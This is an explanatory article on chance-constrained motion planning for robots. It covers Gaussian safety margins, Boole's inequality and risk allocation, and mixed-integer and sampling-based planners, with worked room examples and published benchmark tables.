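# Chance-constrained motion planning: how it bounds risk, and whether learned rewards and formal specifications can replace its hand-made constraints and costs

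## What does it mean to plan a motion with bounded risk?

Chance-constrained motion planning is a family of methods in robotics and control engineering for choosing a path when the position of the robot, or of the things around it, is uncertain. The planner searches for the path that minimizes a cost function while keeping the probability of failure, usually collision, at or below a limit that a person has set, such as 1%. Researchers have tried these methods on aircraft, spacecraft, robot arms and wheeled robots among pedestrians, mostly in simulation and sometimes on hardware. The limit has an exact mathematical meaning, but it depends on things that people write by hand, including a description of where the robot must not go and a model of the robot's errors. Other research tries to obtain some of these from recorded human behaviour or from rules in a formal logic.

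### A robot in a room

The *state* of a robot is the list of numbers that describes its situation at one moment. Two coordinates may be enough for a small robot on a flat floor; a car also needs a heading and a speed, and an arm needs the angle of every joint. A *control input* is a command, such as a steering angle or a motor torque. The *dynamics* are the equations that give the next state from the present state and the input. Planners usually divide time into steps, so a plan is a list of inputs u₀, u₁, …, uₙ₋₁ together with the states x₁, …, xₙ that the dynamics predict from them. The states that obstacles rule out form the *unsafe set*, O. A *cost function*, J, scores each plan by its length, duration or fuel use. A plan is *feasible* if it meets all the constraints, and the planner looks for the feasible plan with the lowest cost.

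A robot small enough to treat as a point has to cross a room 10 m long and 6 m wide, containing five rectangular obstacles, in twenty steps of roughly half a metre. Its cost is the length of the path. If the robot followed the plan exactly, the best path would consist of straight lines that touch the obstacles and bend at their corners. Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014) observe in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* that an optimal plan typically pushes against one or more constraint boundaries and so leaves no margin for error. A tiny disturbance is then enough to carry the vehicle into an obstacle.

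*A Probabilistic Particle-Control Approximation of Chance-Constrained Stochastic Predictive Control* (Blackmore, Ono and colleagues, 2010) lists three sources of uncertainty in a robot's motion. The robot has to estimate its starting state from noisy sensors. Wind, turbulence and other disturbances act on it as it moves. The equations for its dynamics are only approximate, or change abruptly when a component fails, for example in a wheeled vehicle with unreliable brakes. A robot that shares space with people also can't predict exactly where they will walk. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens, 2026) simulates such a robot in a corridor 40 m long. The corridor has no landmarks, so the robot's estimate of its own position drifts. The predictions for each pedestrian also become less certain over time.

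A chance-constrained planner therefore works with a *state distribution*, a probability distribution over where the robot will be at a given time. The most common choice is the Gaussian, or bell curve, which needs only a mean and a covariance matrix. The mean is the centre of the cloud of possible positions, and the covariance matrix gives the cloud's size and shape. Suppose the position error of the robot in the room is Gaussian at every step, with a standard deviation of 0.2 m along each of the two floor axes. Both diagonal entries of the covariance matrix are then 0.2² = 0.04 m². The other two entries are zero because the errors along the two axes are independent in this example. If the robot tended to drift diagonally, those entries would not be zero, and the cloud would be an ellipse instead of a circle.

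These numbers let us calculate the risk along a path. Where the path touches a corner, a quarter of the cloud lies inside the obstacle. Where it runs beside a long obstacle at a distance of 0.2 m, the robot has about a 16% chance of actually being inside the obstacle at any given step. That chance falls to 2.3% at 0.4 m, 0.13% at 0.6 m, and about three in ten million at 1 m, but it never reaches zero.

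### The problem in full

The standard statement of the problem has a line for the cost and a line for the risk:

minimise E[ J(x₁, …, xₙ, u₀, …, uₙ₋₁) ]

subject to Pr( xₜ ∉ O for every t = 1, …, n ) ≥ 1 − δ

where the states follow the dynamics xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ, wₜ) and wₜ is a random disturbance. E stands for the average over all the ways the errors could fall, since the same inputs may produce a slightly longer or shorter trip each time. The second line is a *chance constraint*: a requirement that a condition hold with at least a stated probability. The number δ is the *risk bound*, the largest probability of failure the planner may accept. With δ = 0.01, the robot in the room must cross without a collision in at least 99 of 100 trips, on average and on the assumption that the error model is right.

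Blackmore and colleagues' version also restricts the inputs to a permitted set and constrains the average trajectory, for example by requiring the average velocity to be zero at the final step. Their chance constraint can cover arrival as well as collision, so that ending outside the goal region also counts as failure. Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026), in *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, require the robot to avoid every unsafe state and end in the goal region, both with probability at least 1 − α. Their α corresponds to δ, but the probability is an average over many planning problems of the same kind, not a guarantee for each one. A computer usually cannot evaluate the chance constraint directly, because the probability is an integral over every possible combination of errors. Planners therefore replace it with something easier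 to evaluate, often an ordinary constraint with a safety margin.

A single plan can have several chance constraints, so more serious failures can be given tighter bounds. Ono, Williams and Blackmore describe a passenger in a small automated aircraft who wants to fly from Provincetown to Bedford, Massachusetts, and spend 5 to 10 time units over a scenic area on the way. The probability of missing either part of the itinerary must stay below 1%, and the probability of entering a no-fly zone or a storm below 0.0001%.

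### One bound for the trip, or one for each step

In the statement above, the words "for every t" are inside the probability, so it is a *joint chance constraint*, which bounds the probability of any failure along the whole plan. Moving those words outside gives a separate *individual chance constraint* for each step, Pr( xₜ ∉ O ) ≥ 1 − δ. The two forms can allow very different plans.

Suppose the robot in the room has a 1% bound on its collision risk at each of its twenty steps, and its plan uses the full 1% every time. These individual bounds don't determine the chance of at least one collision during the trip, which also depends on how the failures at different steps are related. If the errors at different steps are independent, the chance is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If no two failures happen on the same trip, it is 20%. If the error is a single fixed offset that lasts the whole trip,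 and every step is exposed to it in the same way, all the failures happen on the same trips and the chance is still 1%.

Both kinds are in current use. *U-OBCA* (2026), a trajectory planner for vehicles, sets a separate constraint for each pair of time step and obstacle, so the room would need a hundred constraints. Serfling and colleagues' bound covers a collision with any pedestrian, but only at one time step, while Natraj and colleagues' bound covers the whole plan. *Provably Safe Trajectory Generation for Manipulators Under Motion and Environmental Uncertainties* (2026) bounds the risk for a robot arm that replans repeatedly as it works. The user's tolerance covers all the planning cycles together, so someone has to guess beforehand the largest number of cycles the task could take.

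Brudermüller, Berger and colleagues (2025) argue in *CC-VPSTO* that joint constraints suit robotics better than per-step constraints because the effects of uncertainty accumulate over time. This seems right when the risk of the whole trip matters. Per-step constraints have some merit for a robot that carries out only the first input of each plan and then replans, since most of the steps covered by the joint bound will never happen as planned. Even then, a per-step figure should not be treated as the risk of the whole trip.

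### Worst cases and penalties

Engineers had two other ways of dealing with the same errors, and both remain common.

*Robust planning*, in its worst-case form, replaces the distribution with a set of possible errors, and a plan counts as feasible only if no error in the set makes it fail. Where the errors have a hard physical limit, this is the stronger guarantee, and it needs no probabilities. If nothing could push the robot in the room more than half a metre off course, a path with slightly more clearance than that would never hit anything. A Gaussian error has no such limit, so for every path through the room, some possible error would cause a collision, and the worst-case problem has no solution. Luders and How (2011), in *Probabilistic Feasibility for Nonlinear Systems with Non-Gaussian Uncertainty using RRT*, give this as a reason to plan with probabilities, and Brudermüller and colleagues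 make the same point about noise with unbounded support, such as Gaussian noise.

A planner can cut the bell curve off at three standard deviations, 0.6 m in the room, and guard against every error inside the cutoff, but about 0.3% of the errors along each axis still fall outside it at every step. Choosing three standard deviations therefore sets a level of risk without stating it. Widening the cutoff reduces that risk but can make the plan too cautious. Natraj and colleagues extend their method to random disturbances by taking the worst case over a bounded set, and they warn that the result can be conservative when the set is large. Blackmore and colleagues give wind as an example of an error that a probability distribution describes better than a fixed set does.

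The other alternative is to keep the probabilities and drop the constraint. The planner adds a *collision penalty*, weighted by the probability of collision, to the cost and minimises the sum. Suppose the room offers two routes: 11 m through a narrow gap, with a 5% chance of collision, or a detour of 14 m with a 0.1% chance. If a collision counts as 50 m of extra path, the total is 11 + 0.05 × 50 = 13.5 m for the gap and 14.05 m for the detour, so the planner picks the gap. With a penalty of 100 m, the totals are 16 m and 14.1 m, and it picks the detour. But if someone then moves a cabinet and the detour grows to 18 m, the planner returns to the gap and its 5% risk, even with the same 100 m penalty. A 1% chance constraint would have excluded the gap in both cases.

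Ono, Williams and Blackmore say that a large penalty on failure cannot guarantee a bound on its probability, because the penalty only sets how much extra distance is acceptable for a given reduction in risk. The resulting risk depends on how much distance it takes to make the path safer in the particular problem. This trade-off suits some purposes, but it is less useful to someone who must certify that a mission will succeed with a stated probability. Ono, Pavone and colleagues (2014), in *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration*, say that the people responsible for space missions usually want an explicit constraint.

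Constraining risk and penalizing it are closely related mathematically. Ono, Pavone and colleagues solve their chance-constrained problem with a penalty. Their algorithm plans with a trial penalty, compares the plan's risk with the bound and adjusts the penalty, typically repeating this 10 to 30 times. The difference from an ordinary penalty method is that the person sets the risk bound and the algorithm finds the penalty. Serfling and colleagues use both a penalty and a constraint. Their planner adds the collision probability to the cost of each candidate path and discards any candidate whose probability exceeds the threshold.

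### From heating oil to spacecraft

The idea began in the 1950s, when Abraham Charnes and William Cooper, with G. H. Symonds of Esso Standard Oil, were planning the manufacture, storage and distribution of heating oil, for which demand depends on the weather. *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents* (Charnes, Cooper and Symonds, 1958) addressed this scheduling problem, and *Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes and Cooper, 1959) presented the general method.

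In *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming* (1972), Charnes, Cooper and colleagues recalled how they arrived at chance constraints. They first modelled the problem as a game against nature, which is worst-case planning, but the "clairvoyant malevolence" of the opponent in such a game seemed a poor description of weather. The company's policy was also to supply all demand, yet demand in some winters could exceed what it was able to meet, and had already done so several times. They therefore wrote the policy as a chance constraint, a rule that holds almost all the time. The same paper distinguishes individual from joint chance constraints, and the mathematics of joint constraints goes back at least to Miller and Wagner's *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints* (1965).

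Water managers began using the method in the 1970s. About thirty years later, control engineers began applying it to vehicles by combining it with planners that optimise a path over a finite future period. Blackmore (2006), in a Massachusetts Institute of Technology report, considered vehicles that must reach a goal while avoiding obstacles, despite errors in their position estimates and models. Blackmore, Ono and Williams (2011), in *Chance-Constrained Optimal Path Planning With Obstacles*, contrasted their probabilistic treatment with earlier work that assumed bounded errors, and tested it on an aircraft avoiding obstacles.

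Space agencies had particular reason to be interested because they already applied such bounds by hand. Before the rovers Spirit and Opportunity entered the atmosphere of Mars, ground operators decided whether to correct each trajectory by comparing the probability of a safe landing with a threshold, which was 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity, according to Ono, Pavone and colleagues. Operators cannot do this once the descent begins. When the Curiosity rover landed in 2012, a signal took 14 minutes to travel between Mars and Earth and the whole descent took 7, so the spacecraft has to do any risk assessment during descent on board.

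### What people supply

Before a chance-constrained planner can run, people have to give it four things. For the robot in the room they are short enough to write on a card:

- the unsafe set: the coordinates of the five rectangles;
- the uncertainty model: a Gaussian position error with a standard deviation of 0.2 m along each axis;
- the risk bound: δ = 0.01 for the whole crossing;
- the cost: the length of the path.

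Researchers openly acknowledge that people supply these inputs. Blackmore and colleagues call the region in which the vehicle must stay "operator-defined", and Brudermüller and colleagues call the permitted probability of violation "user-provided". The planner's guarantee depends on these inputs, so if a sixth obstacle is missing from the list, the 1% bound does not cover it. The cost determines which of the many sufficiently safe paths the robot takes, including whether it passes close behind a person's chair to save ten centimetres.

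Proposals for replacing these inputs start from demonstrations or formal specifications. A *demonstration* is a recorded trajectory of a person or expert doing the task, from which an algorithm can try to infer what the person was avoiding or trying to achieve. When the result is a score for trajectories, researchers often call it a *reward*, which is a cost with the sign reversed. A *formal specification* is a requirement written in a logic with exact meaning, so that a program can check any trajectory against it. For example, it might require the robot to reach the door within 30 seconds and never come within a metre of the desk on the way.

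## How does a bound on probability become a constraint a computer can solve?

Researchers usually avoid computing the integral in the chance constraint by working in two stages. They first convert a bound on the risk at one flat wall into a minimum distance between the planned path and that wall, and this conversion is exact when the errors are Gaussian. They then split the bound for the whole trip into many single-wall bounds, using an approximation that errs toward overestimating the risk.

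### The margin at one wall

Suppose a straight wall runs along one side of the room. Let h be an arrow of length one pointing straight at the wall, and let g be the wall's position along that direction. If x is the robot's position, hᵀx is how far along the same direction the robot is, so the robot is clear of the wall as long as hᵀx ≤ g. For a wall 6 m up the second axis, h = (0, 1) and g = 6, so the robot's second coordinate must be at most 6.

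Call the planned position μ, which is the mean of the cloud, and call the covariance matrix Σ. Seen along the single direction h, a Gaussian cloud becomes an ordinary one-dimensional bell curve with mean hᵀμ and variance hᵀΣh. How far the cloud spreads parallel to the wall makes no difference. The probability of staying clear is therefore

Pr( hᵀx ≤ g ) = Φ( (g − hᵀμ) / √(hᵀΣh) )

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed variable with mean zero and standard deviation one is at most z. The fraction inside the brackets is the planned clearance in standard deviations.

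The chance constraint requires this probability to be at least 1 − δ. Because Φ rises steadily, it has an inverse, Φ⁻¹, which converts a probability back into a number of standard deviations. Applying the inverse to both sides and rearranging gives

hᵀμ ≤ g − Φ⁻¹(1 − δ) · √(hᵀΣh)

This is *constraint tightening*. The new condition contains no probability. It applies to the planned position instead of the uncertain one, and it moves the wall inwards by a safety margin. A plan meets the tightened constraint if and only if it meets the chance constraint, so no approximation has been made yet. For the robot in the room, √(hᵀΣh) is 0.2 m and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326, so limiting the risk at this wall to 1% requires a margin of 2.326 × 0.2 = 0.465 m.

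The margin grows slowly as the bound gets stricter because the tails of the bell curve fall off very fast. It is 0.618 m for a risk of 0.1% and 0.744 m for 0.01%, and each tenfold cut in risk adds between 10 and 20 cm.

With linear dynamics and Gaussian disturbances, Σ is the same for every path the planner tries. The dynamics and disturbances determine the size of the cloud of possible states at each step, and the planner's inputs only move its centre. So a program can compute all the margins before the search begins, then pass a deterministic problem to a standard solver. If the cost is also linear, this is a linear program, which computers solve quickly even with thousands of constraints.

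The spread of the robot's possible positions depends on how it corrects its errors along the way. Suppose gusts push the robot by a random amount at every step, with a standard deviation of 0.05 m, and it never corrects. The variances add, so after twenty steps the standard deviation is 0.05 × √20 = 0.224 m, which needs a margin of 0.52 m at 1% risk. If the robot measures its position and removes half of the error at each step, the standard deviation settles at 0.058 m and the margin at 0.13 m. Ono, Williams and Blackmore include such a correction in their planner by adding a term proportional to the current error to each planned input. However, a large error can require more force than the motors can produce, and the resulting errors are no longer Gaussian. Their planner treats this saturation as another kind of failure and sets aside part of the total risk bound for it.

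### Adding up the risks of a trip

The joint chance constraint covers the whole trip. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose one wall matters at each of the twenty steps, giving twenty constraints. (A real obstacle has several sides, and the planner must also choose which side to pass.) The probability of satisfying all twenty at once depends on forty coordinates and has no simple formula.

*Boole's inequality* gets around this. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities:

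Pr( A₁ or A₂ or … or Aₙ ) ≤ Pr(A₁) + Pr(A₂) + … + Pr(Aₙ)

To see why, suppose that 5 out of 10,000 crossings of the room are in collision at each of the twenty steps. Then at most 100 crossings involve a collision, and fewer do if some crossings are in collision at more than one step.

A planner can therefore divide the total bound δ into shares δ₁, …, δₙ that add up to δ, and give one share to each constraint. If the risk at every constraint stays within its share, the risk of the whole trip stays within δ. Each constraint involves a single bell curve, so the planner can apply the tightening formula to it directly, computing twenty values of Φ⁻¹ instead of an integral over forty dimensions. The planner also needs no information about how the errors at different steps are related.

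The simplest choice is to make the shares equal. For a 1% bound and twenty steps, each share is 0.05%. Φ⁻¹(0.9995) is 3.29, so the margin is 0.658 m, compared with 0.465 m for a single step at 1%. Making the bound at each step twenty times stricter widens the margin by only about 40%.

Earlier work used a cruder method, the *ellipsoidal relaxation*. It treats the whole trip as one point in a space of many dimensions, draws an ellipsoid around the plan that contains 99% of the probability, and requires every point in the ellipsoid to be free of collision. This is safe, but it rules out many harmless errors, and the waste grows with the number of dimensions. For the forty coordinates of the robot's trip, the ellipsoid has to reach 7.98 standard deviations in every direction, which would mean a margin of 1.60 m in a room 6 m wide. Vitus and Tomlin's *On Feedback Design and Risk Allocation in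 Chance Constrained Control* (2011) compared the ellipsoid with Boole's inequality with equal shares on a problem with two state variables and two constraints. It reported conservatism in the probability of failure of 72.9% for the ellipsoid and 0.7% for Boole's inequality.

### When the sum overstates the risk

The sum in Boole's inequality is the average number of failures per trip. Ono, Pavone and colleagues use this average because their method needs a constraint that adds up step by step, as the cost does, and the probability of any failure doesn't add up that way. The drawback is that a trip with five collisions counts five times.

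As with the per-step bounds discussed earlier, the true risk depends on which failures occur together. With equal shares, it is the full 1% if no trip can fail twice and 0.995% if the failures are independent, so the bound overstates the risk very little. If the error is a single fixed offset and the robot follows one long wall, the true risk is only 0.05%, and the robot stays 0.658 m from the wall when 0.465 m would have been enough.

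Ono, Williams and Blackmore argue that practical problems lie closer to the favourable end, because a vehicle cannot be inside two separate obstacles at once and a collision at one time step does not usually imply collisions at others. They note that under independence the gap is of order δ², so it nearly disappears at the small bounds users tend to choose. The argument is convincing for obstacles far apart, but weaker for a robot that follows a wall while its position estimate drifts slowly, because its errors barely change from one moment to the next.

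Finer time steps make this worse. If the planner divides the same crossing into 40 steps, equal shares raise the margin to 0.696 m, and with 200 steps it is 0.778 m. The actual risk does not grow in proportion to the number of steps, because positions a few centimetres apart mostly fail on the same trips, but Boole's inequality counts each of those failures separately.

### Moving risk to where it is useful

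Equal shares are wasteful for another reason, which has nothing to do with correlation. On most trips the path comes near an obstacle at only a few steps. At the other steps the robot is in open floor, and the share of risk set aside for them does no good. Ono and Williams (2008), in *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, explain this with a racing car. A driver who cuts close to the wall at a corner saves time, while driving close to the wall on a straight saves none. A good driver with a fixed amount of risk to spend will spend it at the corners. They call the division of the total bound among the constraints *risk allocation*, and they give an algorithm for improving it, *iterative risk allocation*:

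1. Give every constraint the same share of the risk bound.
2. Compute the margins for these shares and find the cheapest path that respects them.
3. Separate the constraints whose margin the path touches, which are *binding*, from the rest, which are slack.
4. At each slack constraint, work out the risk that the path really runs there. This is smaller than the share, so lower the share part of the way towards it.
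5. Add up the risk that this frees and divide it equally among the binding constraints.
6. Return to step 2, and stop when the cost hardly improves any more, or when no slack or no binding constraints are left.

In the room, suppose the first path touches its 0.658 m margin at two steps, where it rounds a corner, and stays more than a metre from everything at the other eighteen. Those eighteen steps are allotted a total risk of 18 × 0.05% = 0.9% but use almost none of it. The algorithm can move 0.8% to the two tight steps, which raises each one's share from 0.05% to 0.45% and shrinks its margin to Φ⁻¹(0.9955) × 0.2 = 0.522 m. The other eighteen now have 0.0056% each, which widens their margin to about 0.77 m, but the path was already further away than that. The shares still add up to 1%, so the guarantee is unchanged, and the robot can pass the corner 14 cm closer than before.

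The setting α controls how much risk the algorithm takes back in each round. The new share at a slack constraint is α times the old share plus (1 − α) times the actual risk there. The example corresponds to an α of about 0.11. Ono and Williams used 0.3 in their main test. In the room, that value would free 0.63% in the first round and more in later ones. They found that a larger α made the algorithm settle sooner, but on a slightly worse plan.

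The cost cannot rise from one round to the next, because the old path is still allowed. Step 4 widens only the margins that the path was not touching, and not by enough to reach it. Step 5 then narrows the margins that were constraining the path.

The algorithm may still not find the best division. For instance, it stops when every constraint is binding, even though another division might be better. It also needs a starting division, such as equal shares, that permits at least one path. Suppose the two tight constraints were the two sides of a single gap. The gap must be at least 1.32 m wide with equal shares, but only 1.04 m after the reallocation. If the only way through the room is a 1.2 m gap, a safe path exists, but a search that starts with equal shares finds no path to improve.

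A solver can avoid both difficulties by choosing the path and the shares together. In *Iterative Risk Allocation* (December 2008), Ono and Williams proved that the choice of shares is a *convex* problem if the dynamics are linear, the errors Gaussian, the cost convex and the total bound no more than 50%. In a convex problem, a plan that no small change can improve is the best plan overall. The proof relies on the margin at the average of two different shares being smaller than the average of their margins. For example, shares of 0.05% and 0.45% have margins of 0.658 m and 0.522 m, which average 0.590 m, while the average share, 0.25%, has a margin of only 0.561 m. Averaging two workable divisions, along with their paths, therefore always gives another workable division, with a little room to spare.

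Ono, Williams and Blackmore put the shares into the same convex program as the path, and a standard interior-point solver finds the optimum directly. The solution is still slightly conservative compared with that of the original problem because the program still uses Boole's inequality. The program also assumes that a person or another algorithm has already chosen which side of each obstacle to pass.

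Vitus and Tomlin wanted to optimise the robot's error correction as well as the shares of risk, because better correction shrinks the cloud of possible positions. But the tightened constraint multiplies Φ⁻¹(1 − δ) by the standard deviation, so the problem is no longer convex when both can vary. Their program therefore alternates between improving the correction with the shares fixed and improving the shares with the correction fixed. Each step is easy to solve, but the alternation may not reach the best combination.

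### How much it saves

Ono and Williams first tested iterative risk allocation on a simulated underwater vehicle mapping the floor of Monterey Bay. The vehicle had to travel as low as possible, on average, over a real stretch of seabed, with at most a 5% chance of hitting it during twenty steps of five seconds each. Later in 2008 they ran 237 randomly generated problems in which a vehicle had to stay between two limits using as little control effort as possible, again with a 5% bound. In both tests they compared their algorithm with the ellipsoidal relaxation and with particle control, which draws random samples of the errors and limits the fraction of samples that fail. They measured each plan's true risk with at least 10,000 simulated runs.

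| Method | Seabed: cost | Seabed: true risk | Seabed: time | Random problems: cost | Random problems: true risk | Random problems: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoidal relaxation | 99.3 | under 0.001% | 1.9 s | 0.350 | under 0.001% | 0.05 s |
| Iterative risk allocation | 55.2 | 3.7% | 4.1 s | 0.091 | 3.8% | 0.33 s |
| Particle control | 51.1 | 8.5% | 481 s | 0.096 | 2.8% | 212 s |

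The ellipsoid used almost none of the permitted 5%, so the vehicle flew much higher than it needed to. Iterative risk allocation reduced the cost by 44% over the seabed and by 74% on the random problems. Particle control found an even lower-cost path over the seabed, but it violated the bound. It used only twenty samples, so the 5% limit allowed one to fail, and twenty samples are too few to estimate such a small probability well. It also took 481 seconds to plan 100 seconds of travel. Ono and Williams infer that the best possible cost lies between 51.1 and 55.2, which would put their plan within 10% of it.

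The true risks of 3.7% and 3.8% are well below the 4.9% or so that a plan would have if it used up all its shares and its twenty constraints failed independently. In the random problems, each disturbance shifts the vehicle's position permanently, so a vehicle that is off course at one step is probably off course at the next. These correlated failures are the most likely reason for most of the gap, although some of it may be risk left over at slack constraints. Either way, the plan is more cautious than the user asked for, with a risk about a quarter below the bound. This excess caution is small compared with the ellipsoid's, but larger than "of the order of δ²" implies.

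Neither of these tests included Boole's inequality with equal shares, so we can't tell from them how much of the saving came from reallocating the risk. Vitus and Tomlin did include it, in a simulation where a vehicle could take a long route over the top of some obstacles or a better one underneath, with a permitted risk of 15%. The ellipsoidal relaxation forced the vehicle over the top, at a cost of 0.186 and a true risk of 0.4%. Switching to Boole's inequality with equal shares lowered the cost to 0.146, and optimising the shares lowered it to 0.116, so in this example each step reduced the cost by about a fifth. Vitus and Tomlin describe the second step as a 26% improvement because they measure it relative to the final cost.

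They also tried a simpler method than reallocation, which kept the shares equal but raised them all together. The shares could add up to more than 15%, as long as the actual risks at the constraints did not. This still satisfies the bound because Boole's inequality applies to the actual risks, and most constraints use only a fraction of their share. The cost came to 0.120, nearly as low as with optimised shares, although the program needed 16 rounds and readjusted the error correction in each one. The same method would work for the robot at the corner. A uniform share of 0.45% gives 0.522 m at both tight steps, and the other eighteen steps, more than a metre from any obstacle, add almost nothing to the total risk. Uneven shares help more when several places are tight and a little extra room is worth much more at one of them than at another.

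This is a single simulated example with an unusually generous bound, so the percentages won't carry over to other problems. The weakness of fixed equal shares does seem to be general, though, and it is worst in clutter, where every additional obstacle takes a share of the permitted risk whether or not the robot goes near it. In *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances*, Gracia, Ho and colleagues (2026) criticize an earlier planner for dividing its permitted risk evenly among obstacles regardless of distance. A successor gave each obstacle a share equal to an upper bound on the probability of hitting it, but they consider that planner fairly conservative too. Their own method computes one worst-case probability of being inside any obstacle at each time step, rather than dividing the risk among obstacles, so a distant obstacle doesn't reduce the risk allowed for a near one.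 Their constraint applies to each step separately, however, so a user who wants a bound on the whole trip would still have to add up the bounds for each step.

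## Why are there so many constraints, and how do planners cope with them?

The margin formula works for one flat wall, but the robot in the room has to avoid rectangles. A point is outside a rectangle if it is left of the left side, right of the right side, above the top, or below the bottom. This "or" is a *disjunction*, and it breaks the convexity that makes tightened constraints easy to solve. A path to the left of a cabinet and a path to its right may both be safe, while their average runs through the cabinet. The planner therefore has to choose which side of each obstacle the robot will be on at every time step before it can use a convex solver.

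### Ten obstacles, twenty steps

Suppose someone moves five more cabinets into the room, which makes ten obstacles. A twenty-step trip then has 10 × 20 = 200 pairs of obstacle and step. Each pair has four inequalities, one for each side of the obstacle, and at least one must hold. The planner therefore has 800 inequalities and 200 choices with four options each. That is nominally 4²⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 121 digits.

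Most of these combinations are impossible, because a robot that moves half a metre per step cannot be to the left of a wide cabinet at one step and to its right at the next. But a planner can't fix one side per obstacle for the whole trip, because a robot that goes around an obstacle's corner starts beyond one side and ends beyond another. Fixing one side per obstacle would also still leave 4¹⁰ combinations, about a million.

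Having more pairs also widens the margins if the planner divides the 1% bound equally among them. With 200 pairs, each share is 0.005% and each margin is 3.89 × 0.2 = 0.78 m. The robot then needs a gap 1.56 m wide, up from 1.32 m with twenty constraints, so equal shares again rule out the 1.2 m gap. But the robot's risk on the centre line of that gap is 0.27% per step, counting both sides, so two steps there would use only about half of the permitted 1%.

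Relying on a single side makes the planner even more cautious near corners. Suppose the robot is diagonally off the corner of a large cabinet, 0.3 m clear of each of the two adjacent sides. It would hit the cabinet only if its position were off by at least 0.3 m in both directions at once, which has a probability of about 0.45%. A planner that relies on one side counts every position across that side's line as a collision, even positions past the end of the cabinet, so it estimates the risk at 6.7%.

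### Letting the solver choose the sides

A *mixed-integer program* leaves the choice of sides to the solver. It adds a variable z, which can only be 0 or 1, for each combination of obstacle, side and step, 800 in all. Let h be an arrow of length one that points out of the obstacle through one side, g the position of that side along h, and m the safety margin. The inequality for that side becomes

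hᵀμ ≥ g + m − M(1 − z)

where M is a large number, say 100 m. If z = 1, the planned position μ has to clear the side by the full margin. If z = 0, the right-hand side drops by 100 m and every position in the room satisfies the inequality. A further constraint requires at least one of the four z's of each pair to equal 1.

Blackmore, Ono and Williams combined a program of this kind with Gaussian margins in 2011. Solvers usually search the combinations by *branch and bound*:

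1. Let every z take fractional values and solve the resulting convex problem. Its cost is a lower bound, because no real choice of sides can be cheaper.
2. Pick a z that came out fractional, and make two copies of the problem, one with that z fixed at 0 and the other with it fixed at 1.
3. Solve each copy. Discard it if it has no feasible path, or if its lower bound is above the cost of the best complete plan found so far.
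4. Repeat with the remaining copies until none is left.

The best complete plan is then provably the lowest-cost plan that the margins allow. However, the number of copies can grow exponentially. The lower bounds are also weak at first, so the solver can discard very few copies. If all four z's of a cabinet equal ¼, each inequality has 75 m of slack, so the cabinet has no effect on the relaxed problem. The lower bound may then be little more than the cost of driving straight through the furniture.

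Strawser and Williams (2022), in *Motion Planning Under Uncertainty with Complex Agents and Environments via Hybrid Search*, timed such a program on simulated vehicles in flat environments with varying numbers of convex obstacles and a 20% risk bound. It took considerably longer to find a first plan than either of the two alternatives they tried. They explain that the program must account for every obstacle, so a large field makes it enormous even when the path passes only a few of them. The formulation they tested also cannot represent a non-convex obstacle, such as an L-shaped one. A user could cut the L into two rectangles, but every extra piece adds another choice at every step.

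### Growing a tree and checking the risk on the way

Choosing a side is trivial once the planner has a position to check with a known mean and covariance. A program can use the formula for a single wall to compute the risk at each of a rectangle's four sides, then keep the smallest. Ten rectangular obstacles require forty such evaluations per step and no search.

Planners that build paths piece by piece can take advantage of this. A *rapidly-exploring random tree*, or RRT, starts from the robot's current state. It picks a random point, finds the nearest states already in the tree, simulates a short motion from them towards the point, and keeps the new branch if it is collision-free. It repeats this until a branch reaches the goal. In 2010 Luders, Kothari and How added a chance constraint, so a branch must also meet the risk bound, and called the result CC-RRT.

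Luders (2014) extended the method in *Robust Sampling-based Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Uncertain Environments* by deriving an upper bound on a path's total risk that a program can evaluate for each candidate as the tree grows. The planner can limit the risk of single steps as well as of the whole path. Because this check adds up the risks along the candidate path, the planner does not have to reserve any of the allowed risk for a cabinet at the other end of the room, and the 1.2 m gap stays passable. Luders also ran the planner on a wheeled rover that had to avoid moving robots and pedestrians.

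The drawback is that the path may be indirect, because the search stops at the first branch that reaches the goal, and random points shaped that branch. CC-RRT*, a variant in the same thesis, keeps rewiring the tree so that the path approaches the best possible one as the number of samples grows, but it does not guarantee how close the path will be after any fixed amount of computing time.

### Choosing a route first, then a trajectory

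Strawser and Williams divide the work between two programs. A *region planner* searches for a route, an ordered list of places the robot should pass through. A *trajectory planner* then optimises the motion along that route under the risk bound. They call the combination *hybrid search* because it mixes discrete and continuous decisions.

Their regions come from the edges of the obstacles. In two dimensions, a ray extends outwards from a corner and bisects the angle between the two neighbouring faces. In three dimensions, a flat sheet extends outwards from an edge in the same way. Making the trajectory cross such a ray or sheet determines which side of the obstacle it passes. Planning a route therefore takes only a handful of decisions about the edges that matter, rather than a choice of side for all 200 pairs. The construction works for any surface made of flat faces, including non-convex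 ones such as a measured seabed.

Optimising a trajectory takes the most computation, so the region planner calls the trajectory planner only once it has a route that visits every goal. If that route can't meet the risk bound, the search breaks it into pieces and tries other routes. Strawser and Williams compared this with an *interleaved* version, which optimises a trajectory every time the route grows by one region, and with two chance-constrained tree planners, CC-RRT and CC-RRT-Connect. CC-RRT-Connect is a variant of CC-RRT that grows one tree from the start and another from the goal.

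The test simulated an underwater glider exploring Kolumbo, a submarine volcano off Greece. Depending on the task, the glider had to cross open water, visit three goals, stay within 50 m of the seafloor, or sweep a small or large area in parallel lines. The table gives the time, in milliseconds, to find the first feasible plan on a desktop computer.

| Planner | Open water | Three goals | Near seafloor | Small sweep | Large sweep |
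|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid search | 55 | 133 | 69 | 102 | 556 |
| CC-RRT | 11 | 148 | 1,064 | 100 | 992 |
| CC-RRT-Connect | 11 | 104 | 388 | 97 | 754 |
| Interleaved hybrid search | 37 | 90,440 | 17,437 | 4,018 | no plan in 5 minutes |

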